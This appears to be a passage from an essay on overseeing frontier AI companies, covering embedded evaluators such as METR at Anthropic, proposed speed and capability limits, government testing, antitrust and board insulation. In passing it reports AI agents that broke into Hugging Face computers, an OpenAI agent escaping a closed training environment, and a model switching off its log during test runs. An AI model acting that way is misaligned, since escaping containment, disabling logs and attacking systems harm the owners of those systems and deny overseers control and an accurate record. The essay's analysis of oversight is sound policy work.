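In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did.

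The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety promises, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. In the launch example, someone who read only the final report might learn that the model had left its log on in 50 runs. An evaluator working alongside the company's staff could also see the first 200 runs, in which the model switched the log off three times. This access directly addresses the bias that comes from choosing when to stop testing.

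Anthropic began in October with METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for the role, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment and workspace, but can require them to leave some sensitive findings out of what they publish.

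METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason if some of those developers are careless. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, so readers know that evidence is missing, though they cannot judge it for themselves.

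Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government forces them to, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator paid a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work in the same office would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from people with a large stake in the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

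Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar case against METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the legal standards for an accountant's independence. He adds that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

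The loss of authority seems the most serious of these problems. Friendships and low pay may make an evaluator too generous, but METR has at least published that Anthropic withheld evidence. If Anthropic ended its access, METR could do little except say so publicly. A law requiring access would remove that weakness, though the friendships would remain.

### Limits on how fast, and how far

Even with evaluators, a company that waits loses customers to rivals that don't. Agreed limits would address this directly, because every company would wait together.

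In November Amodei turned his plan into five principles for American legislation, covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and the pace of the whole industry. The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that one option is a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days. If it trained a new model every three months and all research stopped for those two weeks, each cycle would take about 15% longer. The real delay is smaller because people and older models keep working during the wait.

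Altman and Brockman proposed limiting AI's capability instead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they wrote that AI should keep people in control, and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explained that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

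A limit on AI models requires a way to measure them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model that gives those words a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is easy to compute, and companies can use it to compare very different models on the same text.

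Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because they could break into computers, which perplexity doesn't measure, so a limit on perplexity alone might not have stopped them.

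Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for the first limit, an organisation to check it or a penalty for breaking it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their plan a fancy way of admitting "there are no limits". The plan restrains nobody for now, but the criticism is too harsh if companies later agree on the details.

### What governments can do

The US government already sees some models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days ahead. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare treated the framework, together with the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models, as a licensing system in practice. Early access lets someone outside the company test a model before the public can use it, but it does not address harm that a model causes during training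 or testing. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works.

In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the message to companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

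Amodei wants more than this, and in June he called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November principles would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, including one that a company used only internally, so they would also cover the internal testing that OpenAI's safety committee may miss.

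Such a law would give the public the most say. It would also create new motives to worry about, because officials have elections to win and military projects to protect. A government that had quarrelled with a company over weapons could punish it by blocking its next model. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process to prevent what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

The law may be a long way off. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the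 University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate.

Changing who owns the companies would go further. Public ownership would end the shareholders' claim on the gains, and elected officials could decide how to share them. But public ownership did not protect the space shuttle Columbia from pressure to meet a deadline, and governments racing for military advantage could be as reckless as companies racing for customers. Under nonprofit ownership, the profit motive can remain, because a foundation that owns shares, like OpenAI's, still gets richer when a model sells well.

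### Rules that suit the leader

Karpf objects mainly to who is making the proposals. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's plan would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has, and that Anthropic would revise the plan whenever it got in the way. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Karpf says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf would rather have existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the law more aggressively.

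One way a rule can protect large companies is by costing smaller ones a larger share of their revenue. If testing and audits cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue on them, based on its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. A startup with $200 million in revenue would spend half. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train.

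The other is harder to avoid. Suppose a rival is three months behind Anthropic at the current pace. If a law halves everyone's speed, the rival needs six months to match Anthropic's current model, so Anthropic can sell the better model for three months longer. But Anthropic also takes twice as long to produce its next model, and gives up the chance to pull further ahead. A speed limit may therefore benefit the leader without being its most profitable option.

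Karpf also wrote that Amodei thinks the public should trust the industry to regulate itself. That was already doubtful after Amodei called for mandatory tests in June, and in November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public. He also opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further or to weaken liability, and both positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits. A company may be right about a proposal in which it has an interest, but legislators would be unwise to let it write the details.

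### Antitrust law

Companies could agree on limits without waiting for Congress if antitrust law did not stand in the way. Felstead thinks regulators might object to cooperation on safety if it involved restricting output, dividing up markets or sharing sensitive information. Even a weak legal case may deter companies from talking. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024, the same year the US antitrust agencies withdrew joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors.

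On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The subscribers have a point, since a slowdown would delay the better products they would otherwise get for their money. A general exemption could also let companies discuss prices while claiming to discuss safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

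Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or reporting accidents. An agreement on pace is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Companies would be safer if a statute set the limit, because they would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another.

### What companies have done alone

Companies can restrain themselves without a waiver. Besides admitting evaluators and adopting the 14-day wait, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Stanton quoted Amodei as writing that the delay would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the company wrote that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

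Anthropic's delay matters because the company had just gone public and Mowshowitz had concluded from its prospectus that it would not slow down on its own. The delay is about as long as the one in Tallarita's example. But Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, and postponing the start of training probably attracts less pressure than holding back a finished product. Outsiders also cannot check whether training would otherwise have begun in November.

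All of these steps are reversible, and the companies chose them when their rivals were also talking about slowing down. Measures that would bind an unwilling company still depend on others. Rivals would have to agree to common limits, Congress would have to make tests mandatory, and any limit that covers China would require an international agreement.

### Whether insulation is still necessary

A strong enough outside check would make insulation less important. Airlines seek profit, but few passengers object, because a regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. If a regulator could test every frontier model and block the dangerous ones, it would matter less whether the company's directors owned shares. The regulator would also cover every company, while an insulated board controls only one, which accounted for about a fifth of the danger in the example with five similar companies.

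But regulators depend on what companies tell them. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, whose two crashes had killed 346 people. An AI company has even more information that outsiders lack, including which tests it ran and abandoned. Evaluators also need its staff to feel free to talk to them, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made that harder.

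A law could protect those employees and guarantee access to the files without any change to the board. Until outside checks have that legal force, they depend on insulation from the profit motive, because a company can stop cooperating whenever it becomes too expensive, unless someone inside is willing to prevent it.

The two kinds of protection could also be combined fairly easily. Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a release and have little expertise in AI safety, while METR has the expertise but no authority. If Anthropic gave its trust the sole right to appoint evaluators, end their access and approve cuts to their reports, managers who disliked a finding could no longer remove it themselves. The trustees would also learn what the tests had found before deciding whether to replace a director.
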